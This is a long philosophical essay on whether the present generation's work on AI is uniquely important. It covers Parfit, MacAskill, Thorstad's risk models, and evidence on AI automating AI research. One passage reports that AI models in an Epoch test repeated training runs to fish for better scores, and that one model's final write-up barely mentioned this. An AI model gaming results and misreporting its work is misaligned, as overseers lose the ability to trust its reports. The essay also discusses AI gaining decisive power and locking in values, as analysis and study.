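# Is one generation's work on AI unusually important, and is it hubris to say so?

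## The claim of unusual importance and three forms of the hubris objection

The hinge of history is a hypothetical period in which people have far more influence over the long-term future than people at most other times. The hinge of history hypothesis is the view that we are living in that period. Members of the effective altruism movement try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. *Hinge of history*, an entry on the movement's online forum, lists the philosophers Derek Parfit and Toby Ord and the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky among those who endorse the hypothesis. The entry describes the idea as arguably implicit in the work of Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote early and at length about the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. The argument now rests mostly on artificial intelligence (AI). Believers expect that AI could match or exceed human abilities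 in all areas, and that how people build and govern it could shape everything that comes after. Critics reply that almost any generation could have thought itself decisive, that the belief flatters those who hold it, and that nobody has the standing to act on it for the rest of humanity.

The phrase "hinge of history" is Parfit's. He made the claim at least three times over three decades, and the philosopher William MacAskill quotes the statements together in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit called the ethics of future generations the most important part of moral theory, because "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote "We live during the hinge of history", because after two centuries of scientific discovery the world was changing faster than ever, and people would soon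 have even greater powers to transform their surroundings, themselves and their successors. He argued that if they acted wisely for a few centuries, humanity would survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" and could spread through the galaxy. MacAskill also quotes Parfit's practical conclusion that "what now matters most is that we avoid ending human history".

Parfit made the boldest version of the claim in a 2015 talk at the Oxford Union. He said that the observable universe probably contains no other intelligent beings. If so, only humanity could give rise to a civilisation that fills the galaxy and lasts for billions of years, and the present might be the critical period in the history of the universe, since "we could blow it". MacAskill points out that Parfit asserted all this in print without arguing for it. In the talk, Parfit gave one short argument, which was that a large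 asteroid, among other things, could end human history while everyone lives on one planet, so the danger will lessen once people have settled others.

These statements presuppose longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future should be a key moral priority now. Longtermists give a life the same weight whenever it occurs, and they note that civilisation might last for billions of years and settle other solar systems. In that case, nearly everyone who will ever live has yet to be born, and a small improvement in the odds of a good future could outweigh a large benefit to people alive today. Longtermists are therefore interested in existential risk, which Ord defines as a risk "that threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", a definition that *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) adopts. Extinction is the obvious example, but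 a permanent worldwide tyranny would also qualify, because it would prevent the survivors from achieving most of what they might have. Scholars usually date the academic study of such risks to a 2002 article by Bostrom.

MacAskill identifies two views of the future that lead people to believe in a hinge. The first is what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the time of perils, in which a species gains the technology to destroy itself before it has the wisdom to handle it, but is safe for a long time if it survives. A dangerous period is not necessarily a hinge. Later centuries may matter more if they are more dangerous still. If the danger never falls, humanity probably has no very long future to protect. And if nobody can reduce the danger, it gives the people living then no special influence. The second view is value lock-in, in which whoever controls a new technology can use it to keep their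 values in force indefinitely. Superhuman AI is the usual candidate, and the decisive period might then last only a few decades.

Both pictures tend to feature a single turning point. Ord writes that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a different possibility, in which smaller social harms from AI accumulate until they pass a critical threshold. People living through such a decline could be losing the future without there being any moment that they, or anyone later, could identify as the turning point.

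### Four claims in one phrase

Someone who calls the present unusually important may mean any of four things, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

The boldest claim is that the present is more influential than any other time, past or future. A slightly weaker claim is that it is among the most influential times. MacAskill examines a version of the weaker claim, that people alive now are "among the very most influential people ever", out of an astronomical number who will ever live. He suggests that "among" could mean, for example, being one of the million most influential people. Several generations could share that distinction, but it would still be very rare if humanity goes on to settle the stars.

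A much smaller comparison may be enough for practical purposes. A philanthropist can spend money now or leave it to successors, but cannot send it to the past and probably cannot send it a million years ahead. The relevant question is therefore whether the present matters more than the times to which we could pass resources, which MacAskill takes to be roughly the next thousand years. He considers this more plausible than the same claim about all of time, but still unlikely, because most of what makes the present special will probably also be true of the next few centuries.

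The remaining claim is only that what people do now matters a great deal, without ranking this generation against others. Suppose this century carries a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity and the next century a one-in-five chance. This century would not be the most dangerous, but nobody would call it unimportant. Conversely, if no generation can do much about the far future, one of them must still rank first, but that ranking would mean very little.

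Writers, including Parfit, easily slide between these claims. His 1984 sentence is about "the next few centuries", a period in which people alive today have no special place, while the 2015 talk is about "now". MacAskill acknowledges that he is testing a somewhat bolder claim than Parfit's and gives two reasons for doing so. First, anyone who accepts the view he attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, that the arrival of superhuman AI settles the whole future, has already accepted the superlative claim and cannot retreat to "very important" when it looks improbable. Second, anyone who thinks a later time will be more influential has a reason to save for it. Both points seem right, but neither is a problem for someone who thinks only that AI is dangerous and that people now can make it less so.

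Karnofsky's "most important century" draws on several of the four claims. Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, set out the thesis on his blog, Cold Takes. According to *The "most important century" blog post series*, the 21st century could be the most important ever for humanity, because advanced AI could automate scientific and technological progress and bring a deeply unfamiliar future much sooner than most people imagine. The definition has two main parts. First, humans cease to be the main force in world events (Karnofsky 2021, *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*). Then whatever replaces them creates highly stable civilisations that populate the galaxy for billions of years. *The Most Important Century*, the forum edition of the series, suggests that the replacements might be "digital people" (conscious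 minds that run as software) or AI with aims of its own. If the values of these civilisations are fixed from the start, this century would be the most important for all intelligent life in the galaxy. Karnofsky thinks it very unclear whether that would be good or bad.

He uses "most important" to mean more than eventful. The people living in the century must also be able to work out what to do, which he calls a big "if" (Cold Takes). A century might bring the largest change in history and still leave them with no idea.

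### Influentialness

MacAskill's own measure treats that difficulty as part of the definition. The influentialness of a time is how much expected good a unit of resources can do if someone spends it directly then, rather than investing it. Expected good is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability, added up. The measure comes from a model of philanthropy by the economist Philip Trammell, which one can write in outline as

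expected good at time *t* = *a*(*t*) × *u*(*x*)

Here *x* is the amount the giver spends, and *u*(*x*) rises more and more slowly as *x* grows, because the best opportunities are funded first. The factor *a*(*t*) is influentialness, which reflects how good the opportunities are at time *t*. When *a*(*t*) is twice as high, the same sum does twice as much good.

Two imaginary cases illustrate this measure of influence. In the first, someone in 1910 knows what Adolf Hitler will go on to do and could talk him out of entering politics, but does not. This person does not change history but still counts as highly influential, because the measure concerns the good a person could do rather than the good they actually do. In the second, a hunter-gatherer could shape the entire future of the human race but is in no position to know it. MacAskill calls such a time "pivotal" but not influential, because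 the hunter-gatherer could not have turned resources into expected good.

The hunter-gatherer example also applies to AI. Someone can believe that the next twenty years of AI development will settle the long-run future and still deny that this is an influential time, because they think nobody yet understands AI well enough to push in the right direction. MacAskill thinks that later people may be more influential than people now, even with worse opportunities, simply because they will know more. In his example, a correct choice about how to use some resources is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0. If I have a 60% chance of choosing correctly and a successor would have an 80% chance, I should hand the resources over, and should accept a loss of up to 0.2 in value to do so.

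Strictly, MacAskill wants to apply the measure to a person at a particular time, not to a whole period. A farmer in a remote part of the Central African Republic may live in the most influential century and have no access to any of its opportunities. This is a small technical adjustment in his paper, but it has a political implication, because on his account only some members of "our generation" hold the influence.

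People who share much of MacAskill's outlook have criticized his definition. Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, argues that it doesn't match Parfit's reason for thinking the present critical, which is that humanity may not survive it. MacAskill's formulation includes an astronomical number of future people, so anyone who knew it to be true would also know that humanity survives, and would have no reason to hurry to prevent extinction. Mogensen instead proposes that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical, which allows for a serious chance that there will be hardly any. He argues that this seemingly minor change undoes MacAskill's argument from priors.

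Mogensen also asks whose beliefs determine "expected good". MacAskill answers that the probabilities are our own. But we can see what the hunter-gatherer's opportunity would lead to, so by our probabilities taking it has enormous expected value, which implies the opposite of MacAskill's verdict on the case. Moral ignorance raises a similar problem, because bad values make a person less likely to pick the best option but don't make that option any worse. Mogensen suggests imagining that the people of the past had tried to do the most good they could. We would use their factual and moral beliefs to work out what they would have chosen, and our own to work out how much good it would have done. This gives the verdict MacAskill wants on the hunter-gatherer, but it makes the definition more roundabout.

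The distinction between spending and investing is harder to fix. MacAskill counts time spent increasing the number of impartial altruists as investment, yet he suggests that people in 1600 may have been influential through shaping lasting values, for instance through religious institutions. If investment meant any use of resources for the sake of the distant future, everything longtermists recommend would be investment, nothing they care about would count towards influentialness, and there would be no question of whether to spend or invest. I see no easy solution within MacAskill's framework. The problem matters most for AI, where much of the proposed work consists of changing what institutions and future decision-makers will value.

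Other definitions share the trouble with MacAskill's. In *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?*, a survey article in *Political Philosophy*, Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025) test six definitions from philosophical, futurist and activist writing and propose a seventh that draws on decision theory. They judge each definition by whether it puts human agency at the centre, bears on decisions, and has implications for the use of resources. None fully meets all three criteria. Agency belongs among them because an asteroid that nobody could deflect would make a century momentous without giving anyone in it a choice. Roussos and colleagues conclude that existential risks warrant urgent attention, that strong action against them does not depend on this being the most critical time in history, and that work on particular risks and decisions is more productive. This conclusion is compatible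 with the claim that the present matters a great deal, but it gives believers a reason to stop arguing that the present matters most.

### Three charges of hubris

The word "hubris" covers three objections. A believer could be guilty under any one of them and innocent under the others.

The charge of improbability is that few times can be the most important, so ours probably is not. MacAskill's argument from priors is its most developed form. The argument is strong against the claim that ours is the most influential time ever and weaker when the comparison is with the next thousand years. It has no force against the claim that the present matters a great deal, because any number of times can. The relevant evidence is about the world, not the motives of believers: how many people are likely to live in the future, whether the present differs from other times in ways that go with influence,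 such as its rate of economic growth, and how good the reasons are for expecting AI to make some choices permanent.

The charge of bias is that people believe their time is decisive because the belief flatters or serves them, or because the present is most prominent in their minds. MacAskill makes a version of this charge against himself and Parfit, on the grounds that current events are easier to see than past or future ones and that people who want more action against extinction have a motive to overstate the risk. Memory may add to the effect. Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, lists historical milestones that seem to arrive at ever shorter intervals, then suggests that the pattern may come from people and history books giving equal space to exponentially longer stretches of time as they go further back. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025)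 describes this kind of explanation as partly true but probably incomplete, since the greatest milestones of the past 700,000 years have probably kept their importance.

Past claims of this kind are also evidence. Malthus (1798), in *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, reported that recent discoveries and the spread of printing had persuaded "many able men" that they were approaching changes decisive for the fate of mankind. Weighing this evidence would require knowing how many such claims have been made and how many proved wrong, and a few striking quotations are not enough to establish this. Pardee, a research centre at the University of Denver, warns of the opposite error, "inflection-point fatigue", in which people who have heard too often that this time is different ignore the claim when it is true.

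Whether interests bias the claim is a more delicate question. In *Doing good in an age of big tech and declining democracy*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2026) argues that longtermism presents artificial general intelligence as humanity's most important philanthropic project and encourages people to play down the harms and environmental damage of big AI. Crary quotes Elon Musk as saying of his own businesses, "They are philanthropy." Karnofsky now works at the AI company Anthropic, according to the notes to the podcast episode *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)*. He published his thesis before he took that job, so the job cannot explain how he came to believe it, though it might make the belief harder to give up. Facts like these are a reason to check an argument more carefully and rely less on the word of the person making it, but they do not show that its conclusion is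 false.

The charge of presumption is that a few people have no right to act for all humanity and its descendants, however high the stakes. It would survive even if this generation's work on AI were unusually important. Glover (1984), in *What Sort of People Should There Be?*, wrote that if "we" decide on a programme to change human nature, it will be a central moment in our history. Someone making the charge would first question who that "we" is. Answering them requires moral and political argument about consent and authority, and evidence of what people have done when they believed that everything was at stake. Population estimates and studies of memory don't help. Richard Fisher (2020), in *Are we living at the "hinge of history"?*, reports a warning that states have often met perceived threats with draconian measures, and that the emergency powers grow with the threat. He notes that some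 researchers who fear malevolent AI or other catastrophic technologies have suggested that the world may need constant surveillance of every living person.

Answering one form of the hubris objection can strengthen another. If proponents of the claim proved that a few AI developers could permanently set the values of a civilisation lasting billions of years, they would answer the objection that the claim is improbable. But everyone else would then have a much stronger reason to ask who gave those developers the authority to do so.

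## Calculations of what is at stake: the size of the future and the risk to it

The idea that a few AI developers could decide the fate of nearly everyone who will ever live comes from multiplying the number of people who could live in the future by how much people now can change the chance that they will. The number of possible future people is enormous on almost any assumption. It is harder to know whether a civilisation in the degree of danger that many longtermists believe we face could expect to last long enough for such large numbers to matter.

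### How the large numbers arise

The smallest of the well-known estimates of the number of future lives requires no new technology. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, supposes that Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. If each person lives for about a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives, or ten thousand trillion. Carlsmith (2021), in *On future people, looking back at 21st century longtermism*, gets the same total from ten billion people per century over hundreds of millions of years. Bostrom's population figure is modest, since about eight billion people are alive today, but a billion years is a generous assumption because humanity could die out long before Earth becomes uninhabitable.

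The total would be much larger if people settled other stars. Bostrom suggested in 2003 that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, might contain 10¹³ stars, each able to support ten billion people, for a total of 10²³ people alive at once. Carlsmith adds that if such a population lasted for a hundred billion years, there would be 10³² lives in all. This figure assumes that people could settle all those stars and that nobody else lives there.

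The largest figure, 10⁵⁸ lives, comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). He imagines self-replicating probes that travel at 50% to 99% of the speed of light. According to Pablo (2022), in an online encyclopedia entry, they could reach 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars before the expansion of the universe carried the rest out of range. If a tenth of those stars had a planet that supported a billion people for a billion years, there could be about 10³⁵ biological lives. Bostrom then replaces the planets with computers that capture most of each star's energy and run emulations of human brains. *Superintelligence 8*, an online discussion of one of the book's chapters, puts the available computation at about 10⁸⁵ operations. A hundred-year life takes roughly 10²⁷ operations, so that is enough for 10⁵⁸ lives.

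This last step assumes that software minds would be conscious, that their lives would be good, and that they would count as much as ours. Bostrom calls 10⁵⁸ a lower bound, but his 2013 article used somewhat different assumptions about stars and brains and gave a lower bound of 10⁵² digital lives, a millionth as many. An online commenter on the passage objected that future minds might not resemble separate human lives, and that counting them "gives a quantitative vibe to something we know very little about".

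All these figures count lives that could happen. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, instead estimates the expected number, weighting each possible future by its probability. If humanity stays on Earth, his estimate is about 10¹⁴ lives, or 100 trillion, based on 11 billion lives a century for a million years. Allowing for space settlement and digital people raises it to 10³⁰. He also reports 10²⁸ for a sceptic who gives the settlement of the solar system a 1-in-10,000 chance and rules out going any further. That figure seems to be a mistake, because he puts a settled solar system at 10²⁷ lives, and one ten-thousandth of that is 10²³. The corrected figure is 100,000 times smaller but still supports his conclusion that the expected number of future lives is vast.

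Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, reach 10¹⁴ by another route. They suppose that humanity has a 0.1% chance of surviving for the full billion years, with ten billion people in each century. They apply the charge of hubris to sceptics too, writing that it "seems hubristic" to be more than 99.9% confident that humanity will not survive that long.

They use this total to compare ways of spending money. A $20 billion asteroid deflection system might halve a one-in-a-million risk of extinction this century. Multiplying that reduction by 10¹⁴ future people gives 50 million lives saved in expectation, at $400 each. In another example, they assume that £1 billion of grants would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points, an effect nobody has measured. A £10,000 donation would then do as much good as saving 10,000 lives, whereas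 the best health charities save about four people for that amount.

### The time of perils and the one-in-six estimate

Sagan pictured the time of perils as a stage that many worlds might go through, in which some civilisations limit what anyone may do with their new knowledge and others perish. On Earth, the period began with nuclear weapons. Engineered pathogens and AI could make it worse. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air. A rocket can stand on the launch pad for a long time, or drift through space for much longer, but in between it must keep climbing or crash. Ord developed the view at length in *The Precipice* (2020).

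Ord put the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six, and the risk from AI alone at one in ten, as AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reported. AI accounted for more than half of the total. He put all natural risks together at one in 10,000, and climate change at one in 1,000. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning not to take the numbers as precise or completely objective, and says he meant them to show "the right order of magnitude".

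One in six was in line with other estimates from people who studied the subject. In 2013 Bostrom described estimates of 10–20% for the century as fairly typical, and an informal poll at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes had given a median of 19% for extinction by 2100. Forecasters outside the field were less worried. Newberry reports that in 2021 the median on the prediction platform Metaculus was 1% for extinction by 2100, from more than 700 estimates. Extinction is narrower than existential catastrophe, but that probably explains only part of the gap between Metaculus and Ord. In a later lecture, *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk from climate change was falling, because countries had made progress on emissions and extreme warming looked less likely. He thought the risk of nuclear war had risen since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and noted that the public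 had become much more aware of the dangers of AI.

### Why high risk alone does not make the stakes astronomical

Someone who believes both in a vast future and in a one-in-six risk might expect each belief to strengthen the case for action. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that they pull against each other. He begins with a simple model, which he takes from Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*. Each century also carries the same risk *r* of extinction, after which there is no more value. The expected value of the future is then

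*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk is 20% per century, the entire future is worth only four times as much as one century, but if the risk is 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand times as much.

Now suppose that someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without affecting later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survival brings *v* for this century plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything afterwards, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is

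*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*

Halving a 20% risk does exactly as much good as halving a 2% risk, because a more dangerous world has more risk to remove but a shorter future to protect, and these two effects cancel out. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only *v*, the value of one more century. Reducing the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, say from 20% to 19% or from 2% to 1%, does less good in the more dangerous world.

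The answer changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose that risk falls to a low level *q* after this century and stays there. Survival is now worth *v*/*q*, so the gain is

*fr* × *v*/*q* = *fv* × *r*/*q*

Suppose the risk this century is 20% (*r* = 0.2) and an action removes one hundredth of that risk (*f* = 0.01). If the risk stays at 20% in every later century, the action gains 0.01*v*. If the risk falls to one in 10,000 per century after this one (*q* = 0.0001), the action gains 20*v*, which is 2,000 times as much. The action and the present risk are the same in both cases, so almost all the value in the second case comes from the assumption that later centuries will be safe.

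The length of the perilous period matters too. Thorstad's formula gives these gains from the same 1% cut, with the risk at 20% until the perils end:

| Perilous centuries, including this one | Later risk 1% | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2*v* | 2*v* | 20*v* |
| 2 | 0.16*v* | 1.6*v* | 16*v* |
| 5 | 0.09*v* | 0.8*v* | 8.2*v* |
| 10 | 0.04*v* | 0.3*v* | 2.7*v* |
| 20 | 0.01*v* | 0.04*v* | 0.3*v* |
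| 50 | 0.01*v* | 0.01*v* | 0.01*v* |

Thorstad offers a comparison with a single life. If you had a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, with a long and happy life to follow, you should do a great deal to survive it. If you faced the same daily chance for a year, you would almost certainly die whatever you did, and it would make more sense to enjoy the time you had.

In the model, a civilisation facing a constant risk has even a 0.1% chance of surviving for a billion years only if that risk is below about one in a million per century. At 20% per century, the chance is practically zero. Greaves and colleagues are therefore assuming a 0.1% chance that humanity becomes extremely safe. That seems reasonable, but it means that their figure of 10¹⁴ people already depends on the time of perils ending.

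### Growth as a way out

The simple model's least realistic assumption is that every century has the same value, because later centuries could have more people with better lives. Thorstad tests what happens if value grows instead. If a century's value rises in proportion to the number of centuries elapsed, the gain from the action is *fv*/*r*, so at 20% risk a 10% cut is worth 0.5*v*. If value rises with the square of the number of centuries, the same cut is worth 4.5*v*. If it rises with the cube, as it might for a civilisation expanding through space in every direction, the cut is worth 60.5*v*. Growth increases the gain far more when risk is low. With squared growth and a risk of 0.2%, a 10% cut is worth about 50,000*v*.

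Exponential growth in the value of each century would overturn the result. Growth of 25% a century, or only about 0.2% a year, would exactly offset a 20% risk per century and make the total value infinite. Thorstad replies that nothing grows exponentially for ever. At 2.1% a year, for example, world income per person would pass $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries. He adds that income is not the same as value, since a person a million times richer than another is not a million times better off.

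His models have value rise steadily from its present level, whereas AI might produce a sudden jump. Newberry estimates that Earth alone could support about 10¹⁴ digital people, roughly 10,000 times the present population. Suppose that every century after this one were worth 10,000*v*, and that the risk stayed at 20% forever. The future beyond this century would still last only four centuries in expectation, but each would be worth so much that a 1% cut in today's risk would gain about 80*v*, more than in the example where the perils end. Believers in AI's importance therefore have a second way to argue that the stakes are large, but it requires them to accept that digital people would be as valuable as human ones and would arrive soon, before the continuing risk had killed everyone.

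### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

Most believers' case depends on the perils ending. A general hope of progress is not enough to show that they will, because believers think the danger comes from new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Thorstad considers three arguments that the perils will end and finds them all too weak.

One is that people will settle other planets. Parfit argued this, and Sagan thought that every surviving civilisation would have to become spacefaring. Settlement would protect against asteroids and supervolcanoes, which are unlikely to strike two planets at once. But on Ord's own figures, all natural risks come to one in 10,000, out of a total of one in six. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from a machine able to take control of Earth, or from people able to release a pandemic here. Distances between stars might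 give real protection, since a threat could take years to arrive, but settlement on that scale is many millennia away, and the table shows how much would be lost through such a delay. Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, concedes that humanity would have to reduce all the risks, not just one or another. That is the best reason to take settlement seriously, since distance would help against many dangers at once, including unknown ones, but settlement is still a poor reason to expect safety soon.

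A second argument is that humanity will grow wiser. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent and suggests that it may acquire prudence, patience and unity as a civilisation, even if individuals do not improve much. Thorstad objects that neither Ord nor Sagan explains why this should happen or how it would reduce risk by so much. He also tries to show that unity would have a limited effect. A government that represents 5% of the world's people would have twenty times as many to protect if it became a world government, and so at most twenty times as much reason to protect them. For India or China, each with over 15% of the world's people, the factor would be less than seven. But how much more a government would care is a poor measure of how much safer the world would be. If two states are building dangerous weapons because they fear each other, uniting them could remove most of the danger without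 either caring more about the future. Thorstad's doubts about patience are more persuasive, because voters may reject a government that is much more patient than they are.

The third argument comes from economics. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) proposed that existential risk might follow the path some economists have suggested for pollution, which rises while a society is getting rich and falls once it can afford to clean up. In his model, producing consumer goods increases risk and producing safety reduces it. As people grow richer, further consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should move workers and research into safety. Under some conditions, this shift drives the risk towards zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years.

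Thorstad considers this among the best arguments available, but he makes two objections. First, the model attributes risk to consumption, whereas the people who most fear AI and engineered pandemics attribute it to technology, and safety research can itself create dangerous technology. For example, a system that can push asteroids away from Earth can also push them towards it. Second, the model describes what a society *should* do with its resources, which may not be what it will do. Safety is a global public good, so each country would prefer that others pay for it, and its main beneficiaries have not been born.

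### AI as the end of the perils

Thorstad's case against the time of perils is incomplete because it leaves out the argument that believers in AI's importance would rely on most. This is the argument that AI could end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks. Thorstad mentions it in a footnote but does not address it, because it raises too many difficult questions for one paper.

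They could mean two things by it. The modest meaning is that developing powerful AI is dangerous only once, like the rocket's ascent, and that this danger ends if it goes well. But if Ord's one-in-ten risk from AI disappeared after this century and his other risks stayed the same, humanity would still face a risk of about 7% per century. Removing one hundredth of today's one-in-six risk would then gain roughly 0.02*v*, barely more than if the AI risk had continued.

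In the ambitious version, AI would also suppress the other dangers by detecting engineered pathogens, preventing wars and keeping anyone from building a worse AI. This could bring the later risk down to one in 10,000 or lower. But this protection would have to work against every serious threat for thousands of centuries, which depends on whether AI could lock in an arrangement for that long. It would also give some person or machine extraordinary power over everyone else, and if that power went to the wrong hands, the result would itself be an existential catastrophe.

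A rapid end to the perils can dominate the calculation even if it is unlikely. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the risk falling to one in 10,000 after this century and a 90% chance to it staying at 20%. The 1% cut is then worth about 2*v*, still 200 times as much as with constant risk. To bring the value down to the level of the simple model, Thorstad would have to show that a rapid end to the perils is extremely improbable, whereas his replies mainly show that the arguments for it are weak. But the smaller its probability, the more the case relies on a tiny chance of vast value, which many people consider a bad guide to action.

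### The case without astronomical numbers

Carlsmith says the case for reducing existential risk need not depend on astronomical numbers, and Thorstad partly agrees. Thorstad accepts that some efforts may be worth their cost for their benefits to people alive today. He also sympathises with Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing its own destruction.

The simple model itself gives large values if *v* is ten billion lives, about the number of people Greaves and colleagues expect to be born this century. Reducing the century's risk by one hundredth is then worth 100 million lives, even if the risk never falls afterwards. If their two examples are reworked with a constant risk of 20%, the asteroid system saves 25,000 lives in expectation instead of 50 million. At $800,000 per life, it is a poor purchase compared with the best health charities. With the same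 risk, the AI grants save 500,000 lives for £1 billion, or five per £10,000, against about four for the charities. Even if future people count for nothing, the grants save nearly one life per £10,000, provided the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people now alive.

These results depend on the assumption that £1 billion would reduce the risk by 0.001 percentage points. If the true effect is ten times larger, AI safety is a better use of money than the best health charities even if future people are not counted. If it is a hundred times smaller, the grants are a bad use of money unless the future is very long. Without astronomical numbers of future lives, supporters of AI safety work need evidence about what particular projects achieve. They can still argue that AI matters a great deal, but they can't conclude, as Bostrom did from a future of 10⁵² lives, that even the tiniest reduction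 in existential risk might be worth more than saving a billion people. In Thorstad's simple model, an action that reduces this century's risk by one trillionth of its level is worth about a hundredth of one life.

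## Arguments about mechanism: how AI could make present choices last

No institution has ever lasted for thousands of centuries, so anyone who expects AI to create one has to explain how. The usual explanation has four steps. First, AI takes over improving AI. Progress then speeds up, perhaps enormously. That speed gives some country, company, small group or AI system decisive power over everyone else. Finally, whoever holds that power uses AI to preserve particular values or institutions indefinitely. The evidence gets weaker with each step. Researchers can already test how much AI research AI can do, but the last step has no precedent.

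### How much AI research AI can do

By spring 2026, AI was doing much of the programming at the companies that develop it. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, reports that most people he met at leading AI companies and around Silicon Valley "now code entirely through AI systems", and that more and more of them also let AI write the tests and check the code. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, so he sees this work up close and has a stake in it. He also cites SWE-Bench, which tests whether a model can fix problems in real software. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, probably close to the highest score possible given the errors in the test. Clark concludes that AI has automated a major component of AI research and speeds up everyone who works on it.

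Automating one component has a limited effect. Under Amdahl's law, if AI does a share *p* of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. Automating half the work makes the job twice as fast, and automating 90% makes it ten times as fast. When a reader of Import AI, Clark's newsletter, raised this limit, Clark replied that the reader might be right. He was very confident that AI would keep getting better at engineering, but saw little evidence that it could produce big new scientific insights.

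The remaining work is varied, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has made a first attempt to catalogue it. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* lists more than sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Epoch has also tested whether AI can carry a whole project from idea to result. In the test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours each on graphics processors, without internet access. Each model had to invent a better way to improve a language model after its main training. Epoch compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

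On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and at similar running times it achieved only 15%. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up barely mentioned them. If people have to check everything an AI researcher reports, it saves much less labour than it was supposed to. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training and still failed to match its result, so thinking of the idea was not the only difficulty.

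The test was harsh in one respect, because Epoch picked a human method that had worked, and most ideas researchers try fail. A fairer comparison would give human teams the same budget and count how often they found something as good. Owen and Bye also say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

Other tests of open-ended work support the same conclusion. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) argues that most evaluations mislead because they use narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2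 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

The best evidence on the other side came the same month. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with the company's AI, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, in the newsletter Understanding AI). It is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach until Claude overtook him near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

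That proof makes it hard to argue that AI can only do routine engineering. But mathematics suits AI unusually well, because a computer can easily check whether a proof is right. AI research requires expensive experiments with noisy results, and Epoch's test shows the risk of letting a model choose which results to report.

### When progress accelerates and when it fades

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines what would happen if AI could eventually do all AI research and development but the supply of computer chips stayed fixed. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. Eth and Davidson focus on software because improving it doesn't require building factories, so an intelligence explosion could happen fastest there.

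The initial jump would come from the number of copies a company could run. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running it, so in 2025 a company that could train one could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies. Eth and Davidson expected that number to reach many millions within a few years. The first automated researchers might be slow, however. If they needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million of them would do only as much work as a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson estimated that AI software was doubling in efficiency about every six months, and guessed that full automation might cut the doubling time to a month or two.

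Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find. In their simplified example, a single AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the efficiency of the software. The same chips can then run two researchers, who together write two papers a month. The table continues the example for two cases, in which each doubling takes either three times or one and a half times as many papers as the last.

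| Doubling | Researchers at work | Papers needed if they triple | Months | Papers needed if they rise by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

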